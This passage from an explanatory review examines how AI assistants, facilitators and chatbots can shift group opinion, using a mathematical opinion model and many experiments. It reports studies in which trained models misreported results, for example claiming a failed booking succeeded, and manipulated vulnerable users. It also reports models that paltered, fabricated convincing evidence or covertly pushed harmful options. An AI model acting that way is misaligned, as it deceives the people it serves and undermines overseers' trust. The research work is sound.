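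The group members first write their opinions on a question privately. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winners. The members rank these, criticise the top one and receive revised versions. The researchers trained both models on participants' responses, so the system's objective is to write statements that people endorse.

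People preferred the AI facilitator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were other participants with brief training, not professionals. Group members' own views also moved closer together, with more of them on the same side of a question. The difference between the percentages on the two sides grew by about eight points on average, but it did not grow among people who only read each other's opinions.

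The Habermas Machine did not play down objections, even though it was rewarded for agreement. Its first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, which matched the minority's share of the group. After members criticised a statement, the revised version gave minority opinions a weight of 36%. Meeting recaps usually skip this revision step, which added the extra weight.

A later stage produced the finding most directly relevant to steering. In that stage, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions in separate groups, and opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

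Hidden steering would produce this pattern, but so would groups finding the same arguments convincing. To tell the two apart, Tessler and colleagues measured how often the AI's statements leaned further towards one side than the group's middle opinion did. Groups that saw more of these slanted statements did not move significantly further in that direction (p = 0.15), and the researchers concluded that AI bias had not caused the shifts. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate was slightly positive and the test could have missed a modest effect. Having some groups discuss the same nine questions without the AI would have been a better check.

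Some evidence suggests that the procedure matters more than the AI. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, the members' views converged in a similar way. Any person or AI that drafts a statement for a group may be able to shift the group's views.

Critics have mostly questioned what the system is for and why people trust it. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, argue that participants may have judged it favourably because they believed it was objective, a belief that could rest on a misunderstanding of how it works. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that it gives humans a secondary role in their own deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's related argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. A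 company choosing a supplier has less reason to worry about this, because it has to make a choice in the end, but it should still want to know if an apparent agreement hides a serious objection.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) mention only one replication, the original team's own work with the representative sample. They also call for tools that continuously check whether an AI mediator treats participants fairly.

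### From strangers to colleagues

Nobody told the facilitators in these experiments to favour a particular charity, city or candidate. If the shift away from the women's fund is real, a facilitator instructed to be neutral caused it. Separate research tests assistants that are given a side to favour.

The participants were strangers who typed to each other for an hour or less and then never met again. In a five-minute chat, a facilitator that posts once a minute has a good chance of determining which proposal the group is considering when time runs out. The seven colleagues can think about a proposal overnight and change their minds. They also know far more about the suppliers than most participants knew about the charities, so repeating a proposal should influence them less.

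Other features of a workplace could make a facilitator more influential. The participants had equal status and used pseudonyms such as Badger and Llama. In an office, a summary that opens with the manager's view may discourage others from contradicting it, and employees may assume that a facilitator installed by the company speaks for the company. Teams would also use the same facilitator repeatedly, so a shift of a few percentage points that hardly matters in one budget meeting could matter a great deal to a supplier if it recurred in hundreds of them.

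One advantage of a shared facilitator over an assistant that rewrites emails is that everyone can see what it posts. If it reports that the group is leaning towards A, someone who prefers B can dispute this. But the group can't see the discussion it would have had without the facilitator. Parisi and colleagues could detect the shift only because they had over two hundred discussions without a facilitator for comparison, and few companies will have similar data.

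## A mathematical model of how small edits shift a group

If an assistant tilts every email in a thread slightly towards one supplier, the tilt could fade as the seven colleagues argue, or build up as they respond to one another's tilted emails. The experiments on writers, readers and facilitators were too short to show which happens. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out when each outcome occurs.

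The model is adapted from one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In an older model by Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of the opinions around them, and a well-connected group normally ends in full agreement. Friedkin and Johnsen's model allows people to stay partly attached to their initial opinion, so some disagreement can remain however long they talk.

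### One round of emails

The model represents each person's opinion as a number from 0 to 1, like a stance score. Here, 0 means firmly for supplier A and 1 means firmly for supplier B. In every round, the colleagues read one another's latest emails and update their opinions:

*new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of colleagues' opinions as presented*

The weight λ (lambda) is a person's stubbornness. Someone with a λ of 0.3 gives 30% of the weight to her own starting opinion and 70% to what she reads. The average can be weighted, since people listen to some colleagues more than others.

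The words "as presented" are what Tsirtsis and colleagues added. If a writer's opinion is *x*, readers see this instead:

*opinion as presented = m × x + (1 − m) × ν*

ν (nu) is the one position the assistant leaves unchanged, and *m* is the share of the writer's own position that survives. Suppose the assistant leans towards B, with ν at 0.8 and *m* at 0.9. An email from someone at 0.2 reads as 0.26, and one from someone at 0.7 reads as 0.71. An email from a strong supporter of B at 0.9 is toned down slightly, to 0.89. The model only concerns the opinion that reaches the reader, so it applies whether the assistant rewrites an email or summarises it.

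### An unseen eighth colleague

Putting the second formula into the first splits each new opinion into three parts:

*new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ)m × colleagues' actual opinions + (1 − λ)(1 − m) × ν*

With the numbers above, the weights are 0.30, 0.63 and 0.07. The part weighted 0.07 is the same as what an extra colleague would contribute if she always held the opinion 0.8 and everyone gave her that weight, so Tsirtsis and colleagues call the assistant an "invisible neighbor."

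If each of the seven listens equally to the other six, each of those six gets a weight of 0.105. The unseen colleague's weight is only 0.07, so she has less influence in any one round than a real colleague. But the real colleagues change their minds as the discussion goes on, and she never does. Once opinions have settled, her view makes up about 19% of the group's average, while each real colleague's starting opinion makes up less than 12%.

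### When the group moves further than the emails

Suppose the seven start with an average of 0.45, which puts A slightly ahead. If the assistant edited one email from each of them and nobody reacted, the average of the emails would be higher than the average of the opinions by

*one-off bias = (1 − m) × (ν − starting average) = 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035*

This is the model's version of directional bias. To find out where the discussion ends, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is balanced, meaning that each person's opinion carries as much weight across the group as anyone else's. The colleagues' opinions then average out to the group average. When that average has stopped moving, another round must leave it where it is:

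*final average = λ × starting average + (1 − λ) × (m × final average + (1 − m) × ν)*

Solving this for the final average gives

*final average − starting average = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))*

For the seven colleagues, the one-off bias is multiplied by 0.7 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.89. The average therefore rises by about 0.066, from 0.45 to 0.516, which puts B slightly ahead. Without the assistant, the average would have stayed at 0.45.

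The factor exceeds 1 whenever *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. These are the first two weights from the previous formula, so the group moves further than the one-off bias if colleagues' actual opinions count for more in each round than a person's own starting opinion. Here colleagues' opinions have a weight of 0.63 and the starting opinion has a weight of 0.30, so the condition is met.

The growth takes several rounds. After the first, the average has risen only to about 0.475, a smaller shift than the one-off bias, because people keep some of their original view. In the second round, everyone writes from a position slightly closer to B, and the assistant pushes those emails toward B too, which brings the average to 0.490. The average is just under 0.500 after the third round and 0.506 after the fourth, so if the seven vote after three rounds, it will not yet have passed the midpoint.

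A large factor is not alarming in itself. At the same level of stubbornness, a subtler assistant would have a larger factor, up to about 2.33, but that factor would multiply a smaller bias, so the total shift would be smaller.

### An average is not a vote

An average of 0.516 doesn't determine which supplier the seven choose. Suppose three start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two are undecided at 0.5, and the other two start at 0.7 and 0.85. Everyone listens equally to everyone else, and at the end anyone above 0.5 votes for B. Without the assistant, the two undecided people drift to about 0.46, and A wins five votes to two. With it, they end up at about 0.53, and B wins four to three.

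Now suppose that four people start at 0.25 and three at about 0.72. The average again starts at 0.45 and ends at 0.516, but the four who prefer A only reach 0.46, so they still outvote the others. The assistant changes the decision in the first group because two people were close to the line, so a company that wanted to know whether steering mattered would need to look at the undecided people as well as the average.

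Models in which people hold one of two opinions can also produce reversals. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in Opinion Dynamics* describes how people who repeatedly update their views in small discussion groups can turn a minority opinion into the majority one, depending on their unavowed prejudices and on how many of them are contrarians. This can happen without any manipulation, so a reversal in a real thread would be weak evidence that the assistant steered the group.

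### Simulations on real networks

The formula applies only when people are equally stubborn, influence is balanced, and the stance score of an edited text is a linear function of the original score. Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped these conditions in computer simulations. They used real networks of connections from parts of Twitter (81,306 users), Facebook (4,039) and Google Plus (107,614). They modeled the assistant on Gemma 3 12B's actual edits of posts and arguments, estimating the typical score after editing for each original stance score.

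These networks consisted of simulated users. The researchers drew each user's starting opinion at random from around 0.25 or 0.75 and gave users slightly different levels of stubbornness. Some users always had the AI edit their posts and the rest never did. They ran each simulation for 100 rounds and repeated it 20 times.

In the main example, most users started against abortion, and the average opinion stayed on that side when nobody used the AI. Gemma's edits push posts in favour of abortion, and the more users used it, the further the average moved in that direction. The same held across topics, with larger biases producing larger shifts. The shift was greatest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side, as in the case of the seven colleagues.

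With 60% of users adopting the AI, the average moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This was the largest ratio the researchers found as they varied the population, not a typical one. As a rough guide, the factor in the straight-line formula can never exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, so a factor of 8.9 would require people to give their starting opinion a weight of no more than about 0.1. Few people who have spent a year dealing with A's late deliveries would give their own opinion so little weight.

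In the simulations on the Twitter and Google Plus networks, the average opinion settled even though some users' opinions never did, so a stable average can hide a good deal of movement. Everyone's opinions settled when people were stubborn enough.

In a further variation, people became less stubborn as their contacts' opinions moved away from their own starting point, and less likely to use the AI as their views became more extreme. The average moved further in the AI's direction when people's stubbornness fell less readily, and when people with strong views gave up the AI more quickly. This is puzzling because greater stubbornness and fewer users both make the shift smaller in the basic model. Until someone explains the difference, the basic model's predictions about changing habits deserve some caution.

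### How well the model predicts real groups

All of this depends on whether people average opinions in this way. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes the Friedkin-Johnsen model as experimentally validated for small and medium-sized groups, which is unusual among models of opinion. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes validation in real social settings as limited across the field, largely because data on people is expensive to collect.

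*A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) reports one of the better tests. The researchers put 120 students into 30 groups of four and gave each group 15 dilemmas, in which a risky option could bring a larger reward than a safer one. Each student privately stated how confident of success a person should be before taking the risk, from 0 to 100%. The group then discussed the dilemma, usually for about 11 minutes, and the students gave their final opinions. Afterwards, each student divided 100 points among the four members, including themselves, to show how much each had influenced their opinion.

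The researchers used the model to calculate each student's final opinion from the starting opinions and the points. These predictions had a correlation of .87 with the students' actual final opinions. The correlation was .81 for how far each student moved, which is harder to predict. However, the students assigned the points after the discussion, when they already knew whether they had changed their minds. The researchers could therefore use the model to explain the changes afterward, but they could not have used it to forecast them from the starting opinions alone.

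In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) tested forecasts from a simpler relative of the model, in which people move part of the way towards the group's average each round and have no lasting attachment to where they started. Groups of six strangers looked at pictures and estimated the share of a colour or the number of objects, then saw one another's answers and could revise their own twice. Using typical values from other participants, the model predicted a new person's final answer with 31% less error on the colour task and 18% less on the counting task than a forecast that nobody would change their answer.

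Much of the remaining error was unavoidable. The researchers secretly showed some people the same picture twice, with the other players' answers arranged the same way around their own, and many revised their answers differently the second time. This inconsistency accounted for more than two thirds of the model's error.

These experiments support the general form of the model but cast doubt on a λ of 0.3, which Tsirtsis and colleagues also used in several of their simulations. In the study by Friedkin and colleagues, students gave themselves an average of about 64 of the 100 points. In that version of the model, a person's own points also set the weight of their starting opinion. Most people in the picture experiment gave the group less than half the weight, and they gave it less in the second revision than in the first. After both revisions, well over half of the original disagreement remained.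 If coworkers also become less willing to revise their opinions, the later rounds, in which the assistant's influence should accumulate, will matter less than the formula predicts.

No test of the model with human participants included an assistant that edited what people read. The closest test is the 2026 study of networked language models, which replaced the people with AI agents. The agents typically reached agreement at about the speed the theory predicts. But the position they agreed on seemed to depend on the subject and on biases from their training, which is what a shared invisible neighbor would cause.

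### Changing the assumptions for an office

The table shows the supplier example recalculated under conditions less favourable to the assistant. Each case changes only the number described, and the group's average starts at 0.45.

| Condition | Final average support for B |
|---|---|
| All seven use the assistant | 0.516 |
| They exchange only one round of emails | 0.475 |
| Half of what they learn about one another's views comes from talking | 0.487 |
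| Three typical members of the group use it | 0.482 |
| Starting opinions have a weight of 0.5 | 0.482 |
| Starting opinions have a weight of 0.64 | 0.469 |

A stays ahead on average in all but the first case. Conversation helps because the assistant can't edit it, and the result would be the same if readers automatically discounted half the slant in every email. The model assumes that they discount none of it, which may be close to right, since readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment rarely suspected AI unless someone raised the possibility.

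Declining to use the assistant offers little protection in this model, because the assistant influences people through what they read. When three of the seven use it, the other four move at least as far as those three. Which three use it matters more, because the assistant adds 0.06 to an email from someone at 0.2 but only 0.01 to one from someone at 0.7. B therefore gains most if A's supporters use it.

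The model may also underestimate the assistant's influence, because it leaves out any effect that writing with the assistant has on the writer's own opinion. In the autocomplete experiments, people's opinions moved towards the assistant's side as they wrote.

Suppose one of the seven is the manager, and her emails get 70% of the weight that the other six give to colleagues' emails. For simplicity, everyone starts at 0.45. If all seven use the assistant, the final average is still 0.516, because every email passes through the assistant regardless of whose emails carry more weight. If only the manager uses it, the average rises by 0.034. That is about three times the effect of a single user in a group of equals, and not much less than the 0.040 rise when the other six use it and she doesn't. An operator could therefore get half of the full effect by slanting only the manager's emails.

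Influence also changes from one decision to the next. Friedkin and colleagues found that students who had influenced earlier discussions became more attached to their own opinions in later ones, and that more students became completely closed to influence as the experiment went on. If an assistant helps B's supporters win this decision, they could be harder to persuade on the next one, even if the company has switched the assistant off by then.

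The model has no place for facts. An invoice showing what B really charges could move all seven colleagues at once, and averaging their opinions would not predict that. But a group may not use the facts available to it. In an account from UC Santa Barbara of his later work with Francesco Bullo, Friedkin describes a "substantial hazard rate" of groups adopting false positions even on questions where members could explain to one another a method for finding the true answer. Checking the delivery records would protect the seven better than exchanging more emails about them.

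## Experiments on assistants that pursue an objective

The mathematical model assumes an assistant that already favours one supplier. In the text comparisons, such biases mostly appeared without anyone choosing them. An objective could produce a bias that serves somebody's interest, whether an operator writes the objective into the system prompt or a developer trains the model on a reward. Researchers have tested both methods, though nearly always with one person at a time.

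### Steering with true statements

An assistant can favour a supplier without writing anything false, because the same email can be written accurately in many ways. Suppose one of the seven gives it these notes: supplier A is 10% cheaper and delivered 33 of last year's 36 orders on time, while supplier B has never been late but has handled only two small orders. One draft could open with A's price and call 33 out of 36 a solid record. Another could open with A's three late deliveries and present B as the reliable choice. The person who gave the notes might well accept either draft.

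Suppose the vendor scores the assistant by how often its customers renew their contracts. Nothing in the score refers to A, but A is the current supplier. If the assistant writes a dozen drafts and shows the writer the one with the best predicted score, that draft will tend to open with A's price. Training can have the same result with a single draft, because the developer adjusts the model until its first attempt scores highly.

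Summaries leave even more room for this. Someone who reduces forty emails to five bullet points has to drop most of their content, possibly including the late deliveries. A facilitator can also choose when to ask a question. "Are we ready to decide?" is neutral, but it helps A more right after someone praises A's price than right after someone complains about a delivery.

Selecting among drafts can introduce bias even when the drafts differ little. If their stance scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the most favourable of twelve will lean about 0.033 further than a typical one on average. That is close to the bias of 0.035 per email that was enough to change the vote in the mathematical model. The effect depends on what the selection score rewards. Röttger and colleagues, for example, used selection among drafts to reduce distortion.

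### Promoting a book

In a shopping experiment, an AI system influenced people's choices largely through what it wrote about the alternatives. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to receive, using either a search engine or a chat with one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest.

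People who used the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, and those whose chatbot merely listed sponsored books first did so 26.8% of the time. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote these books, the figure rose to 61.2%. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 40.7%, and only 14.6% of these participants reported noticing any bias.

Outright false claims were rare. Even when the chatbot had no instruction to be subtle, they appeared in descriptions of sponsored books only about 3 percentage points more often than in descriptions of other books. Much more often, the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These two behaviors were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The experiment did not control when the models used them, so the association may partly reflect which conversations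 were going well anyway. In the supplier thread, the same behaviors would produce emails that describe A in detail and mention B briefly, with a reservation.

The participants probably didn't care much about their choice, since only about a third kept their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. The seven colleagues have to work with whichever supplier they pick, so they should be harder to steer than someone choosing a novel.

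### Hidden motives with and without tactics

An operator might be able to steer people without knowing anything about psychology. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as dealing with criticism at work). Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

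One agent was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to push a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Type of problem | Neutral agent | Hidden motive | Hidden motive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

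In the paper's abstract, the first two financial figures are 35.8% and 62.3%, but the gap is large with either set of figures. Giving the agent a list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched, but it may have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial problems, 28.9% of people whose agent had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent had only the hidden motive. Most people in both groups still called their agent helpful.

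The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows that a list of tactics adds little to an agent that is already looking for people's weaknesses. They conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people, but the agent without the list had other advantages too. The researchers gave it each participant's personality traits, told it to consider their vulnerabilities, and set up a points system that rewarded it for steering them.

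*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, both with a covert goal, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and told the other not to deceive people or invent information. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

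The results depended on the subject. On public policy, both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the tactics helped on only one of four measures. On health supplements, only the version with tactics changed more people's minds than the cards did, and on one measure the version without tactics did worse than the cards.

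The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The version instructed to use these tactics did so in 30.3% of its replies and the other version in 8.8%, yet the two were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. If this holds in an office, an assistant that favours A could influence colleagues without sounding manipulative.

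### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the earlier warning that training on approval can lead to manipulation. The researchers had Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, talk to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. They then trained the model to produce more of the replies users liked, and repeated the process several times.

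In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk them out of booking by asking questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" In another scenario, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the model more highly.

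The researchers also made only some users easy to manipulate. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved normally with everyone else. In an office, an assistant with this tendency could mislead one trusting colleague while the rest of the team saw nothing wrong. Adding safety examples to the training, or using a second model to filter out bad conversations, helped only in some cases and occasionally led to subtler manipulation.

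This early study shows what training on approval can do, but not how often it happens, because the simulated users were small language models and the researchers chose situations in which misleading people was rewarded. Later work on a chatbot with real users found milder problems of the same type. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question. The developers judged this feedback unsuitable for training the model directly, but they still use it as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, so it continues to influence which ones are selected.

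Developers also train models on ratings from paid evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), this training made the model's fabricated evidence more convincing to evaluators, and the model also picked out fragments of a text that supported a wrong answer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related change in paltering, which means misleading someone with selected truths, as in an email that mentions A's 33 on-time deliveries but omits the three late ones. After training on human feedback, the estimated harm that paltering did to users rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, making it the most harmful of the four misleading techniques examined.

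### Training on sales, votes and persuasion

A company might train an assistant on results instead of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and told them to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions.

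The trained models usually won more often, and harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%, while the other model's share fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%. The increases are worrying, but most of the text contained none of the problems the researchers looked for.

The sales results are more informative about steering. Real people preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. That increase is too small to explain much of the six-point advantage, so most of the improvement must have come from pitches in which the automated check found nothing false. Some of those pitches may simply have been better written.

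Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, trained models specifically to persuade. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers used data from earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The system selected among drafts as in the supplier example, but with an openly persuasive goal.

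Without selection, open models moved opinions by 7.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and selection added 2.3 points. Leading commercial models moved opinions by 9.8 points without selection, and selection added only about 0.6. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves less to choose from. Selection may therefore add little when an operator has already told a strong model to persuade. It might matter more for an assistant with no such instruction, but the study didn't test that.

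Further training after a model's initial learning from text raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. But the researchers checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So rewarding persuasion doesn't ensure that a model says only true things. Colleagues with access to A's delivery records could catch a false figure, but checking each figure wouldn't reveal which true ones the assistant had left out.

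### Eight weeks of covert argument

The strongest evidence against large covert effects comes from an experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot argued against people's views on universal basic income. Most other experiments pay people to have a single conversation about an assigned subject. In this one, 3,160 American voters first spent about four weeks getting used to a chatbot through set tasks, such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks they chose what to discuss with it, and some of them used a version that covertly argued against their view on basic income. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

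The researchers calculated from their results that, in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument would move about 1% of voters in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points), while one open conversation would move 21%. On the study's full attitude scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert argument.

The covert chatbot had a good chance of succeeding. The researchers picked a subject that few Americans have firm views on and that comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. In a separate test, both models they used moved opinions by more than half a standard deviation in a single conversation. When the subject came up less than expected, they added a news story and suggested topics to encourage it.

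Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument had an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, even among people who received it. That is twice the overall figure of 0.034 but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People with the covert version were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it.

The result is a good reason not to assume that every assistant with a hidden instruction can change its users' minds, but it doesn't set an upper limit on covert influence. The researchers told the chatbot to raise the subject only in passing and at most once per conversation, and they didn't train it to persuade. An operator less worried about suspicion could make an assistant more forceful. A forceful public chatbot may lose users, but employees often can't choose a different assistant.

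### Why autocomplete and covert chat may differ

Autocomplete that favoured standardised tests shifted writers' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in one session, while eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot shifted people's opinions by 0.05 points. One likely reason is that the writers were already working on the subject. The chatbot had to fit its argument into a conversation about something else, and typically used only 54 words for it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

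The book experiment supports this explanation. Its chatbot also had a hidden aim, but people were using it to help make the choice it was meant to influence, and the effect was large. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't make persuasion weak. Readers choosing among unfamiliar books may also have had fewer opinions to overcome than voters thinking about a government payment.

Writing may also have contributed by leading people to persuade themselves, whereas chatbot users only had to read a remark. This difference matters less for a colleague who wants a finished draft tidied up. The assistant may barely affect that writer's opinion, but it can still change the email that the other six read.

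Some of the gap probably comes from timing, since the autocomplete studies measured opinions shortly after people finished writing. In the chatbot study, the estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, about three times the overall effect. These people were not a random group, but we would expect this pattern if covert persuasion fades quickly. If so, a nudge in the last email before a vote could matter more than one a month earlier.

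The covert chatbot also always opposed the user's existing view, while the autocomplete assistant took the same side with everyone, including people who already agreed. This difference can't be the main explanation, because people in the open conversation also faced opposition to their views and still changed them substantially. No experiment has compared covert chat and biased autocomplete on the same topic, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

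### A hidden objective inside a group

No published experiment appears to have used an assistant with a hidden objective to mediate a human group's communication, then compared the group's decision with that of groups using a neutral assistant. Hohenstein and colleagues came close by giving pairs only positive or only negative suggested replies, but those suggestions set a tone without favouring a particular decision. Akbulut and colleagues studied one-to-one conversations, which they acknowledge only partly address the manipulation of groups.

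The facilitators that Parisi and colleagues studied and the AI agents that Chen and colleagues placed in a language game also had no hidden target, but both affected the outcomes that groups reached. Parisi and colleagues warn that facilitators could come to satisfy a discussion's organisers instead of its participants.

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people in groups of three to solve a survival problem, discuss an ethical dilemma or write a story. In some groups, one or two of the members were AI agents, and the participants were not told. The agents behaved either supportively or as contrarians, but had no outcome to promote. People were poor at spotting them. Contrarian agents made members feel less safe about speaking up and lowered the quality of the discussion, while supportive agents raised it.

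*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to a steered group. Eighteen pairs of friends, partners or colleagues played consultants to a school and held three discussions by video call with a voice agent called Lisa. They did not know that Lisa had a preferred outcome in each discussion and instructions to nudge them towards it. In one task, they planned a course on global citizenship, and Lisa's preferred outcome was a course that taught students to see humanity as an interconnected system.

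When Lisa sat at a virtual table with both people, they questioned her suggestions together. If she took one person's side, that person sometimes spoke up for their partner to restore the balance. In another version, each person consulted Lisa alone in a private room and then reported back. People did not notice her influence in this version because she presented it as support for their own ideas. When one participant suggested cooking to bring students together, Lisa praised the idea and added that they could trace a spice's journey around the world. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences before consulting her, but came back talking about trade.

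The researchers inferred this influence from recordings and interviews. They had no neutral version of Lisa for comparison and did not measure whether she changed the final decisions, so the pair might have arrived at trade without her. Lisa also spoke as herself, whereas an assistant that edits emails speaks in a colleague's name. But the private rooms resemble how the seven would use such an assistant, because each would work with it alone and the other six would see only the finished email.

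## Evidence from deployed products and workplaces

Office software and social networks have included assistants for several years, so the effects found in experiments may also occur in everyday use. They are harder to measure there because outsiders rarely see an operator's instructions to the assistant, and hardly anyone keeps the original text after the assistant changes it. The social network X publishes some of its instructions, which allowed Tsirtsis and colleagues to test one of its features for a slant.

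### One line in the instructions

The feature is a button called "Explain this post", which gives readers three short bullet points of background from Grok, xAI's language model. The post's author has no say in the explanation, just as colleagues have no say in how an assistant summarises their emails.

The researchers rebuilt the feature by sending X's published instructions directly to Grok, with web search on. They used 78 posts about abortion that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They requested five explanations of each post, which contained 1,170 claims in total, and had GPT-5.4 label each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

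Explanations can reasonably support the posts they explain, as long as they do so equally often for both sides. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

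The posts could have caused some of this gap, if supporting facts were easier to find for the pro-life ones. So the researchers reran the same posts, leaving out one of the four guidelines in X's instructions each time. A guideline asking for directly relevant context made the claims more neutral, and one asking for scientific studies made them less neutral. Only one guideline clearly affected the slant, the one telling Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.) Including this line widened the gap in support by 20 points, and without it the gap was not statistically significant.

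An operator can steer a discussion with a single instruction that doesn't mention its subject. Suppose a company is deciding whether to stay with supplier A or switch to supplier B. The IT department, hoping for livelier discussions, has told the office assistant to challenge established assumptions where necessary. Because A already has the contract, the established assumption is that the company will stay with A, so the instruction could help B. Searching the system prompt for the suppliers' names would not turn up the instruction.

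The audit doesn't show that anyone at X wanted to favour the pro-life side. Under the guideline, Grok is supposed to stay objective on every topic, and the guideline's author may have been thinking of other subjects or trying to correct a bias in the opposite direction. Evidence of intent would have to come from other sources, such as records showing that staff tested the guideline on posts about abortion and liked the result. If X keeps the guideline now that the audit is public, it will be harder to call the slant an accident.

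The posts date from 2016 and cover one topic, so the same line might shift explanations of other topics in a different direction or not at all. The researchers tested a reconstruction of the feature and did not measure whether its explanations changed readers' minds.

### Peer review as a group decision

Scientific peer review is closer to the choice between suppliers. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, three or four researchers usually score each paper and explain their scores in writing. A senior researcher called an area chair then reads the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper. Like the seven colleagues, the reviewers know the subject, and the area chair knows who they are.

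Many peer reviewers now use AI. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Emi's company sells the detector, so it has an interest in finding a large problem. But when he ran the detector on reviews from 2022, it classified no human-written review as fully AI-generated.

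Abdulhai and colleagues used these labels to compare about 9,000 pairs of reviews. The two reviews in each pair were of the same paper, one written entirely by a person and the other by AI. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. In their abstract, they describe the difference as a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3 on a scale that goes up to 10.

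The reasons given for the scores differed more. Based on GPT-4o's labels of the strengths and weaknesses in each review, human reviewers were 58% more likely than the AI to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to discuss whether a method would work at a larger scale.

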